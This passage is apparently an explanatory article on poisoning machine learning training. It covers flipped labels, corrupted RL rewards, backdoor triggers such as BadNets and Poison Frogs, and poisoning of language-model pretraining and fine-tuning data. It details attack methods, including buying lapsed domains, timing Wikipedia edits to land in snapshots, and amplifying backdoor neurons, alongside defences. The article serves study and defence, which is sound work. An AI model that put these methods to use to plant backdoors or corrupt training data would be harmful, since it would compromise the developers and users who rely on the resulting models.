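# How Attacks on Labels, Rewards and Training Loops Compromise Machine Learning, and How to Harden Against Them

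## How models are trained and where an attacker can reach in

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data rather than hand-written rules, so anyone who can change that data, or anything else that feeds the training process, can change the system. Poisoning means corrupting the data, labels, rewards or code used in training so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. An attack on a finished model instead uses a misleading input and leaves the model unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

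### Supervised learning

A supervised learner fits a collection of examples, each with a label that gives the right answer. Take a spam filter with one adjustable number, a weight $w$, attached to the word "prize". For any message containing that word, the filter computes a probability of spam, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The label $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A loss measures how far the probability lies from the label: $-\ln p$ if the label is spam, $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is not. Training lowers the loss in small moves. The slope of the loss as the weight changes, called the gradient, works out here to $p - y$, and a gradient step moves the weight the opposite way:

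$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p - y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

With $w = 0$, the model gives a spam message a probability of $p = 0.5$ of being spam. One training step on that message with a learning rate of 1 raises the weight to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47. If somebody has changed the label to "legitimate", the same step instead lowers the weight to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, because the update doesn't check whether the label is true.

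After many passes through 100 such messages, the weight settles at the value where $p$ equals the fraction labeled spam. Flipping ten of the labels lowers $p$ to 0.9, which hardly matters. Flipping sixty lowers it to 0.4, and the filter starts letting these messages through. A neural network may have billions of weights instead of one, but it learns by the same kind of step.

### Reinforcement learning

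A reinforcement learner learns from numerical scores, called rewards, rather than from correct answers. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that scored well. For a warehouse robot at a fork, the state is its situation at that moment, and the action is turning left or right. Turning left earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, while turning right earns 0 but leads to a back corridor where the next step earns 3.

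The learner is trained to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole trip, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, turning right gives a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ and turning left gives 1. The policy is the rule that picks actions, which here is just a probability of turning right. After each batch of rollouts (complete attempts at the task), the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to higher returns.

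Suppose an attacker who can write to the reward channel subtracts 3 from the reward whenever the robot reaches the end of the back corridor. Turning right now appears to return 0, so the policy shifts towards turning left. The robot makes fewer and fewer right turns, and left turns make up a growing share of the training log.

The main structural difference between the two kinds of learning is that the supervised filter fits a fixed dataset, while the reinforcement learner produces its own data. Flipping a label in the filter's dataset changes only that entry. A corrupted reward changes the policy, which then determines which situations the next batch of data will cover. Correcting the old log afterwards would not fully repair the damage, because the log holds few of the trips down the right-hand corridor that the robot stopped making. Somebody would have to send the robot down that corridor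 again to collect the missing data.

The loop also makes the attacker's job harder. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) lists three obstacles. First, an attacker on a reinforcement learner must act on the current batch without knowing the later ones, whereas an attacker on a supervised learner can study the whole dataset before training begins. Second, consecutive steps depend on each other. In the robot example, an attacker who looked only one step ahead would steer the robot right, because right gives a reward of 0 and left gives 1, and would end up raising its return. Third, the attacker often does not know how the environment responds to actions.

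### The stages of a language model

A modern language model goes through both kinds of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a network on a huge body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. This works like supervised learning in which the text supplies its own labels. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the resulting model as having broad knowledge of the world but no assurance of following a user's instructions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation of Apertus, a fully open model family from Swiss public institutions, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The second generation added 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.

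Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. From these examples, the model learns to answer requests and to refuse some of them.

In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common ways to use these comparisons. In the older one, the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores from that reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

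Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a deterministic rule-based verifier. This might be a test suite for a programming task or a check of the final answer for a mathematics problem. In terms of the robot example, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a rollout is one complete answer. The grader is the program or model that scores that answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the training stages by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program.

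The order of the training stages varies. The models behind *OLMo-Detect* went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while Xu and colleagues ran RLVR before DPO. The division between fixed and self-generated data also has exceptions. DPO usually trains on a stored set of pairs, but the smaller Apertus model used "online" pairs, which developers build from fresh answers by the model in training. Whatever the order or data source, poison that enters at one stage has to pass through any later training, and an attacker at a late stage works on a model that earlier data has already shaped.

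### Who supplies the inputs

Pretraining text is the most exposed part of the pipeline, because anyone who can publish a web page can put text where a crawler may collect it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on later stages assume access that an arbitrary web author lacks. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Developers who publish their data pipelines also show attackers which sources and filters they use, though *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) leaves open how much that knowledge helps.

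Fine-tuning and preference data come from a narrower but still large group of people. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says that instruction data usually comes from crowdsourcing and open-source communities and is difficult to vet. The big laboratories also pay experts for data. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that the data company Mercor works with tens of thousands of experts, who grade model answers against rubrics they write with others in their field. A dishonest contributor could write a bad answer, prefer the worse of two answers, or loosen a rubric. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate such contractors.

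One supplier can also serve many developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the company suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026. The article does not describe any tampering with training data, but a vendor that supplies several developers would be an efficient place to attempt it.

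Users supply data whenever a developer trains on their behaviour. Sun and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, where the user is the state, the recommended item is the action and a click is the reward. An attacker could fake or block clicks, falsify a user's age, or add an item to the recommendations. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) describes systems that keep learning from such feedback as easy targets and cites clickbait as a familiar example.

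Reinforcement learning for language models has created another kind of supplier, the environment vendor. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better slide decks. The vendor builds a clone of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, and may supply the rubric that decides which decks earn a reward. For coding, vendors buy companies' code repositories, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes. Such a vendor controls far more than labels, because it can alter the tasks, what the model observes, what happens after each action, and the score.

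Training also depends on software and hardware. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code as a separate attacker capability, which includes changing the random number generator or third-party libraries, many of them open source. A developer who rents computing power or outsources training has to trust whoever runs the hardware. Staff can use legitimate credentials to reach several of these parts at once.

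| Part of the pipeline | Who can reach it | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web authors, buyers of listed domains, dataset publishers | Documents that the crawler collects |
| SFT examples | Contractors, crowdworkers, open-source contributors | Prompts and model answers |
| Preference data | Annotators, users who rate answers | Which answer counts as better |
| Feedback from live use | Users, operators of fake accounts | Clicks, ratings, user profiles |
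| Simulators and environments | Vendors, open-source authors | Tasks, observations, effects of actions, rewards |
| Graders | Vendors, rubric writers, staff | Tests, rubrics, scoring code |
| Starting model | Publishers of pretrained weights | Behaviour already present before the developer begins |
| Training code | Library contributors, staff | Loss, data order, random numbers, logging |
| Machines | Cloud hosts, partners in distributed training | Weights, updates, stored data |

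### What attackers want

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, can change, and wants. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data, black-box attackers know little or nothing about its internals, and gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they test a defence against the worst case. In supervised learning, a common limit on what attackers can change is that they can submit examples but cannot choose the labels, which researchers call the clean-label setting. For instance, someone who uploads a file to a malware database leaves the labelling to antivirus software.

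Attackers' aims fall roughly into four groups, two of which are general degradation and targeted error. General degradation makes the whole model worse, as when a competitor flips labels at random until a spam filter is useless. A targeted error affects only a few chosen inputs, as when the filter sends one company's invoices to the spam folder but still sorts all other mail correctly.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Suppose the toy filter has a second weight, for an odd phrase that ordinary mail never contains, and an attacker adds a handful of prize messages with that phrase and the label "legitimate". Every gradient step on those messages pushes the second weight down, and ordinary messages never push it back up because they don't contain the phrase. The filter then lets through spam with the phrase but still blocks other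 spam. Vassilev and colleagues treat backdoors as requiring control of both the training data and the later input. That is true for a planted phrase, but the attacker may not need to control the input if the trigger is a topic or situation that will arise by itself.

The fourth aim, specific to reinforcement learning, is to control the learner's whole policy. The attacker picks a target policy, such as "always turn left", and tries to make the learner adopt it in every state it visits. Sun and colleagues argue that plain sabotage is usually harder than this for an attacker who does not know the environment, because the attacker must first work out what the worst behaviour is and then lead the learner to it.

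### How researchers measure an attack

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\big(M(T(x_i))\big)$$

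Here $T$ adds the trigger to a test input $x_i$, $M$ is the poisoned model, and $F$ equals 1 if the output meets the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. If 180 of 200 spam messages with the odd phrase get through, the rate is 90%. This rate needs a baseline, because a filter that already missed 90% of spam would score the same without a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues therefore also measure the rate without the trigger.

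The second measure is accuracy, or some equivalent, on clean inputs, which are data the attacker has not touched. Attacks that aim to degrade the model generally are meant to lower it, so routine testing tends to catch them. A good backdoor barely changes it, so ordinary evaluation can miss the attack entirely. Fendley and colleagues add persistence, which is the attack success rate measured again after further training or after a defence.

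An attacker's effort can be measured by the poison rate, which is the fraction of training items the attacker controls, or by the poison count, which is the absolute number. The same count can give very different rates, since a hundred web pages make up 0.01% of a million-page collection and 0.00001% of a billion-page one. Which measure fits better depends partly on the attacker. The count fits someone who posts web pages, because they choose how many to post but have no control over the size of the rest of the collection, while the rate fits an annotation firm that does 1% of the work.

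Poison rates also depend on the denominator, which differs between papers. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tune on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and report their SFT poison rate as a share of those 4,500. By that measure, a 2% rate is 90 examples, or just under 0.4% of the full set.

Rewards are generated during training, so researchers measure how much an attacker alters them by counting changes as they happen, not as a fraction of a finished dataset. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, add up the absolute difference between the true and the altered reward over every step of training. In the warehouse, the attacker changes the reward by 3 for each trip down the back corridor, so 20 trips add up to 60. The total then grows slowly, because a robot that has learned to turn left rarely triggers another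 change. Sun and colleagues set two separate limits, one on how many rounds of training the attacker may touch and one on how much may change in any single round. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also define success strictly, requiring the target policy to be the best choice under the altered rewards at every stage and in every state the learner can reach.

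## Wrong labels and planted examples in supervised learning

An attacker who poisons a supervised learner faces a problem with a second problem inside it. The attacker picks some training data, the developer trains on them in the ordinary way, and only the trained model shows how well the choice worked. Researchers write this as a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation:

$$\max_{D_p}\; A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p;\, \theta\big)$$

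Here $D_p$ is the poison, which must stay within the attacker's budget, $L$ is the training loss, and $\theta^*$ denotes the parameters that training produces. The attacker's score $A$ depends on the aim. For general degradation, $A$ is the trained model's error on untainted data, as in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). For a targeted error, $A$ could be the probability that one chosen input gets the wrong label, and for a backdoor, it could be the attack success rate.

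The poison affects the score only through training, so in principle the attacker has to train a model to test each candidate poison. Most of the methods below are ways to avoid having to do this.

### A worked example

A nearest-centroid classifier stores the average position of each class and gives a new point the label of the class with the nearest average. If the training set has ten points labelled A at position 0 and ten labelled B at position 10, the averages are 0 and 10, so the boundary lies at 5.

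The attacker now adds two points at 20 and labels them A. The average of class A becomes $(10 \times 0 + 2 \times 20)/12 = 3.33$, the average of B stays at 10, and the boundary moves to about 6.7. A new point at 6, which the clean classifier would have labeled B, now gets the label A.

If both planted points are at position $x$, the boundary is at $5 + x/12$, so the attacker gains by moving them further out. At $x = 72$, the average of class A is 12, beyond B's average. All ten original A points are then nearer to B's average, and the classifier gets half of the clean data wrong, although the attacker supplied only 2 of the 22 training points. The filters covered in a later section easily catch points this far from the rest, so a careful attacker would accept less damage and place them closer in.

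### How far a little poison moves a model

The same reasoning works for models with many parameters, as long as the poison rate is small. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, start from a training set in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples come from a poison distribution $Q$ and the rest from a clean distribution $P$. The training loss is then a weighted mixture:

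$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_P(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L_Q(\theta)$$

Training on clean data alone ends at some $\theta_0$, where the slope of $L_P$ is zero. At that point the mixed loss still has a slope, $\varepsilon g$, where

$$g = \nabla L_Q(\theta_0) - \nabla L_P(\theta_0)$$

The second term is zero, so $g$ is the gradient of the poison's loss at the clean solution. It measures how strongly and in which direction the poison pulls the parameters.

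As the parameters move away from $\theta_0$, the clean examples begin to pull them back. For a small move $\delta$, the slope of the clean loss is about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, or its curvature. Training on the mixture ends where the two slopes cancel, $H\delta + \varepsilon g = 0$, which gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

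with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The minus sign is there because training moves downhill. The inverse $H^{-1}$ turns a pull into a distance: where the clean loss is steeply curved the parameters hardly move, and where it is nearly flat the same pull moves them a long way.

In the centroid example, the parameter is the average of class A and the loss is half the mean squared distance from the points to it, so $H = 1$. Two of the twelve points labelled A are poison, so $\varepsilon = 1/6$ within that class. The planted points at 20 give $g = 0 - 20 = -20$. The formula gives a shift of $20/6 = 3.33$, the same as the shift found above. The match is exact because the curvature of a squared loss is the same everywhere.

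The next question is how much this shift costs on clean data. The clean test loss $R$ is assumed to have its minimum at $\theta_0$ too, so it has no slope there and a small move costs only $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$, where $G$ is the curvature of the test loss. Substituting the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\; g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

Damage should therefore grow with the square of the poison rate, so cutting the rate from 10% to 1% would cut the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number powers of $\varepsilon$ can appear if the losses are smooth enough to expand as power series and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction around $\theta_0$.

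The effect on average performance scales with $\varepsilon^2$ because average performance is at its best at $\theta_0$, where its gradient is zero. An attacker who wants one particular input misclassified cares about the model's performance on that input, which usually has a nonzero gradient at $\theta_0$ and so changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$. At low poison rates, $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$, so a targeted attack can make progress while average accuracy barely changes.

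### What language models do instead

Experiments on language models did not follow the square law. Halder and colleagues pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with varying amounts of poison. Each poison sequence imitated a chat in which a fixed trigger was followed by random gibberish or, in a second set of runs, French text. For every poisoned model, they trained a clean model with the same architecture, token budget and schedule. They then compared the two on held-out clean text without the trigger, to measure general damage. Their poison rates were higher than is usual in backdoor research.

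They measured damage as $\Delta$, the relative increase in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). It roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$. Both $a$ and $C$ drifted during training in the 774-million-parameter model, and both were higher in larger models at the planned end of training. Halder and colleagues built a theory to explain the runs, in which the exponent starts near 1 early in training, then falls in small models and rises towards some value between 1 and 2 in large ones. With an exponent near 1, cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage only about tenfold.

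A fractional exponent means that one of the smoothness assumptions fails. The candidate that Halder and colleagues propose is data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, combined with a learner that ignores everything beyond some cut-off $\tau$. A higher cut-off keeps more of the useful rare examples, so the clean error shrinks like $\tau^{-\beta}$. It also lets in more extreme poison, whose effect grows like $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two are equal when $\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. At that cut-off the parameters are off by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and squaring this gives a damage exponent of

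$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

If $\beta$ is three times $\gamma$, for instance, the exponent is 1.5. It returns to 2 only if $\beta$ is infinite, meaning that the rare examples do not matter.

In language models, the length of training may act as the cut-off. Gradient steps fit the steeply curved directions of the loss quickly and the flat ones slowly, so a longer run reaches flatter directions, where $H^{-1}$ is large and poison has the most influence. Halder and colleagues call this a modelling hypothesis. They found the many nearly flat directions it requires in one model of 168 million parameters, but it also assumes that real training runs happen to last about as long as the time at which the two effects balance, which nobody has tested.

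In their simplified mathematical model, a linear regression that they can solve exactly, the effect of poison depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. With plenty, the poison is spread thinly and the clean examples outweigh it. When many parameters have only a few clean examples each, a single poisoned example can strongly distort one of them. The poison rate then determines how many parameters are distorted, and each of those has a large error. For one setting of the model, the exponent drops from 1 in the first regime to 0.5 in the second, so the first small doses of poison do disproportionate harm. A power law measured at moderate poison rates may therefore not hold at very small ones.

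### Flipped and mislabelled examples

The earliest attacks on modern classifiers changed labels, and they usually targeted support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, with a penalty for every training point inside the margin or on the wrong side. Only those points and the ones on the margin's edge affect the boundary, so one bad point in the right place can shift it a lot. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Biggio and others showed in 2011 that flipping a well-chosen subset of labels could poison even support vector machines trained with a robust method.

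Finding the best subset of labels to flip is hard. An attacker who may flip 10 of 100 labels has about 17 trillion choices, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), another survey, describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that there is no known efficient way to solve it exactly. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) uses a greedy shortcut that tries flipping each label in turn, keeps the flip that raises validation error most, and repeats. For 10 flips among 100 labels, that takes 955 training runs. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) describes a second shortcut, which looks for labels that the clean classifier would get badly wrong but that a classifier trained on them would fit well. Training loss is then low, so the developer sees no obvious sign of trouble.

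In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) altered the training example as well as its label. They took an image from one class, gave it the label of the other, and then adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the retrained classifier's error on a validation set. They derived how the trained boundary responds to a tiny change in the planted point, which gave them a gradient to follow.

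They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they show, one planted image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include one mislabelled image, because the attack starts from a random image with its label flipped and then optimises the image. The error was therefore several times higher with an optimised image than with one that was only mislabelled. However, the training sets were so small that one image was about 1% of the data, and results varied considerably between runs.

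This attack requires knowing the learning algorithm and the training data, and choosing the label of the planted point. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowing the exact training data is generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use a similar dataset instead. They consider the need to control labels a more serious practical limit because, in spam filtering for instance, users provide the labels.

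### Triggers on mislabelled images

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, avoided a visible loss of accuracy by tying the wrong answers to a trigger. They consider a developer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it does well on a private validation set. The attacker can change anything about training, but not the network's architecture. Gu and colleagues mostly needed only poisoned data. They copied some training images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, gave them the labels they wanted, and trained as usual. In some of the digit attacks they also had to adjust the step size or batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker with access only to the data could not do.

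On handwritten digits they ran 90 attacks, one for every pair of a true digit and a false one. In each, at most 0.09% of triggered images escaped the false label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A harder variant trained the network to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. It worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the attack. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set, a share that would be hard for an outsider to supply but easy for a dishonest contractor.

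The better-known test used a dataset of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. Gu and colleagues added a sticker-sized image to stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits, using a different sticker for each of three networks. The networks classified 90–94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 90.2%, 89.3% and 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. In the worst case, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a developer who checked each class separately would probably have noticed. The team also put a sticker on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence, though they tested only one photograph.

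Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. When Gu and colleagues reused a backdoored US network for Swedish signs and retrained its last three layers from scratch, accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. They also found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. An attacker could strengthen the backdoor before releasing the US network by multiplying those neurons' input weights by 20. In their test, this lowered accuracy after retraining to 68.3% on clean Swedish signs and 45.1% on triggered ones.

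The parameter-shift formula helps explain why a backdoor can reduce clean accuracy so little. In the toy spam filter, the clean loss does not change with the odd phrase's weight, so $H$ has no inverse. The square law does not apply, because its proof requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction. Real networks are less clear-cut, but neurons that respond only to the trigger create nearly the same situation.

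### Poison with correct labels

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues removed the need to control labels or alter the input at test time. The attacker picks one target image, say a particular fish, and wants the trained classifier to call it a dog. The poison is a picture of a dog that a human would label "dog", but the network represents it differently from an ordinary dog picture.

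A deep network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer classifies the features. If $f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, $t$ is the target fish and $b$ is an ordinary dog picture, the attacker looks for the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in feature space, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog, with $\beta$ setting the balance. The developer collects the poisoned picture, labels it "dog" and trains on it. To fit this label, the last layer has to shift its boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side. The target fish has almost the same features as the poison, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

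This approach assumes that the attacker knows the feature network and its weights but not the rest of the training data. That is plausible when a developer builds on a public pretrained network and trains only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case with 900 dogs and 900 fish as training images. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target image, and a single poison image was enough every time. An earlier method succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

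The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could always fit the poison exactly. Shafahi and colleagues point out that 100% success is not generally possible. When they retrained every layer of a small network on the CIFAR-10 image collection, a single poison failed. The early layers adapted so that the poison's internal representation again resembled those of its own class, while the target's representation stayed where it was.

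To get around this, they blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different poison images. The network could no longer easily separate the poison from the target, and in 30 trials about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. In a separate test with airplanes as targets and frogs as poison, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for airplanes that were already hard for the network to classify. The attack became less reliable and needed far more poison, although the 50 images were still less than 0.1% of the training data by the paper's count.

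An attacker who does not know the network has a harder task, because two images whose features match in one network may have different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by crafting the poison against several networks at once. Attackers who publish text for a language model's crawler face a similar problem, which a separate section covers.

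### Random errors and chosen errors

Datasets have always contained mistakes, and learners can cope with many of them. The standard model of honest mistakes comes from Angluin and Laird, who let noise affect each example independently. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and noise flips each one with probability $\eta$, the average observed label at an input with true label $y$ is $(1-2\eta)\,y$. With 30% of labels wrong, the average shrinks to $0.4y$ but keeps the right sign. To compensate, the learner needs roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples, which is about 6 times at 30% noise and 25 times at 40%. More data stops helping only at 50% noise, where every label is a coin flip, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains.

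An attacker chooses errors that all push the same way. The centroid classifier shows the difference when only two items are changed or added:

| Change to the training set | Average of A | Average of B | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Flip one label in each class | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Flip two labels from B to A | 1.67 | 10 | 5.83 |
| Plant two points at 20 labelled A | 3.33 | 10 | 6.67 |

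Two random flips could fall in the same class by chance, but they are as likely to move the boundary left as right, and in a large dataset these movements mostly cancel. In the formula, random errors make many opposing contributions to $g$, while an attacker can choose errors whose contributions line up with the most harmful direction.

Kearns and Li put a limit on what any learner can withstand in the worst case. In their model, an adversary may replace each training example with probability $\eta$, choosing both the input and the label. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) states the theorem, no learner can guarantee an error below $\alpha$ if

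$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

For a target error of 1%, the limit is a malicious rate of about 0.99%.

The proof uses two possible rules that can lead to the same training data. The rules agree on every input except one, which makes up 10% of honest data. Among 1,000 honest examples, 100 show this input with its true label. The adversary adds 100 more with the opposite label, so the learner sees each label 100 times. If the other rule had been true, the adversary could have produced the same dataset. Whichever label the learner chooses for that input is wrong under one of the two rules, and under that rule its error is 10%. The adversary needed 100 of the 1,100 examples, which is $0.1/1.1$, or 9.1%.

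More data and more computing power do not help, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). That survey gives the limit as $2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, nearly twice as high, but also states that the tolerable rate can only be proportional to the target error. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this with random noise, which many efficient algorithms can overcome at any fixed rate below one half.

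The theorem shows that using a larger network and more training data cannot guarantee immunity to a fixed fraction of malicious examples. A given network may suffer less harm than the theorem's limit suggests. The limit applies when the data can have any distribution, as *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) points out, and real images and text may be easier to learn from than the worst case. Staying under the limit does not guarantee safety either, because the theorem describes the best possible learner. A malicious rate of 9.1% forces an error of 10% on that learner, while the centroid classifier got half of its clean data wrong at the same rate.

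The theorem also concerns average error, so it is a poor guide to backdoors and targeted attacks. A model that is wrong on one input in a million has a very low average error, even if the attacker chose that input. One dog picture among 1,801 training images was enough to make the model misclassify the chosen fish, and a stop sign with the trigger may never appear in the test data. A very low poison rate can therefore be harmless by Kearns and Li's measure and still achieve the attacker's goal.

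## Poisoned web text in language model pretraining

Before a language model learns from text on the open web, a crawler downloads the pages, an extraction tool reduces them to plain text, and filters discard most of that text. A planted document has to survive all of these steps to affect a model. Poisoning researchers long skipped this problem by assuming that the attacker could write directly to the training set.

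### Buying or timing a place in the dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that an outsider with little money could guarantee that chosen material would get into widely used datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, so anyone who buys a listed domain after its registration expires can decide what later users download. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address.

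At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains. Older lists contain more lapsed domains, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only error messages.

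The captions are part of the published list, so the buyer of a domain cannot change them but can choose addresses whose captions already suit the attack. To test this, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-and-text model on the altered copy. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time.

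Their other attack works on text. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a full copy of the encyclopedia twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the copy preserves whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. Because the copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, an attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$ from the previous round:

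$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the published start time of the current round, and the bracketed terms give the time the software took to reach the same article last time. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour, and about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimate from these figures that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. The median across the language editions they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits and concede that limits on editing speed and IP address bans would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

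Both attacks are fairly easy to prevent. A curator can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and six of the datasets now include these hashes. Checking them also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their files. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day and apply its moderators' corrections. These remedies do not work for the wider web, which has no trusted original and no moderators.

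### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach that much larger part by posting comments on websites that belong to other people. They estimate the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus as a product of three probabilities:

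$$P(\text{include}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

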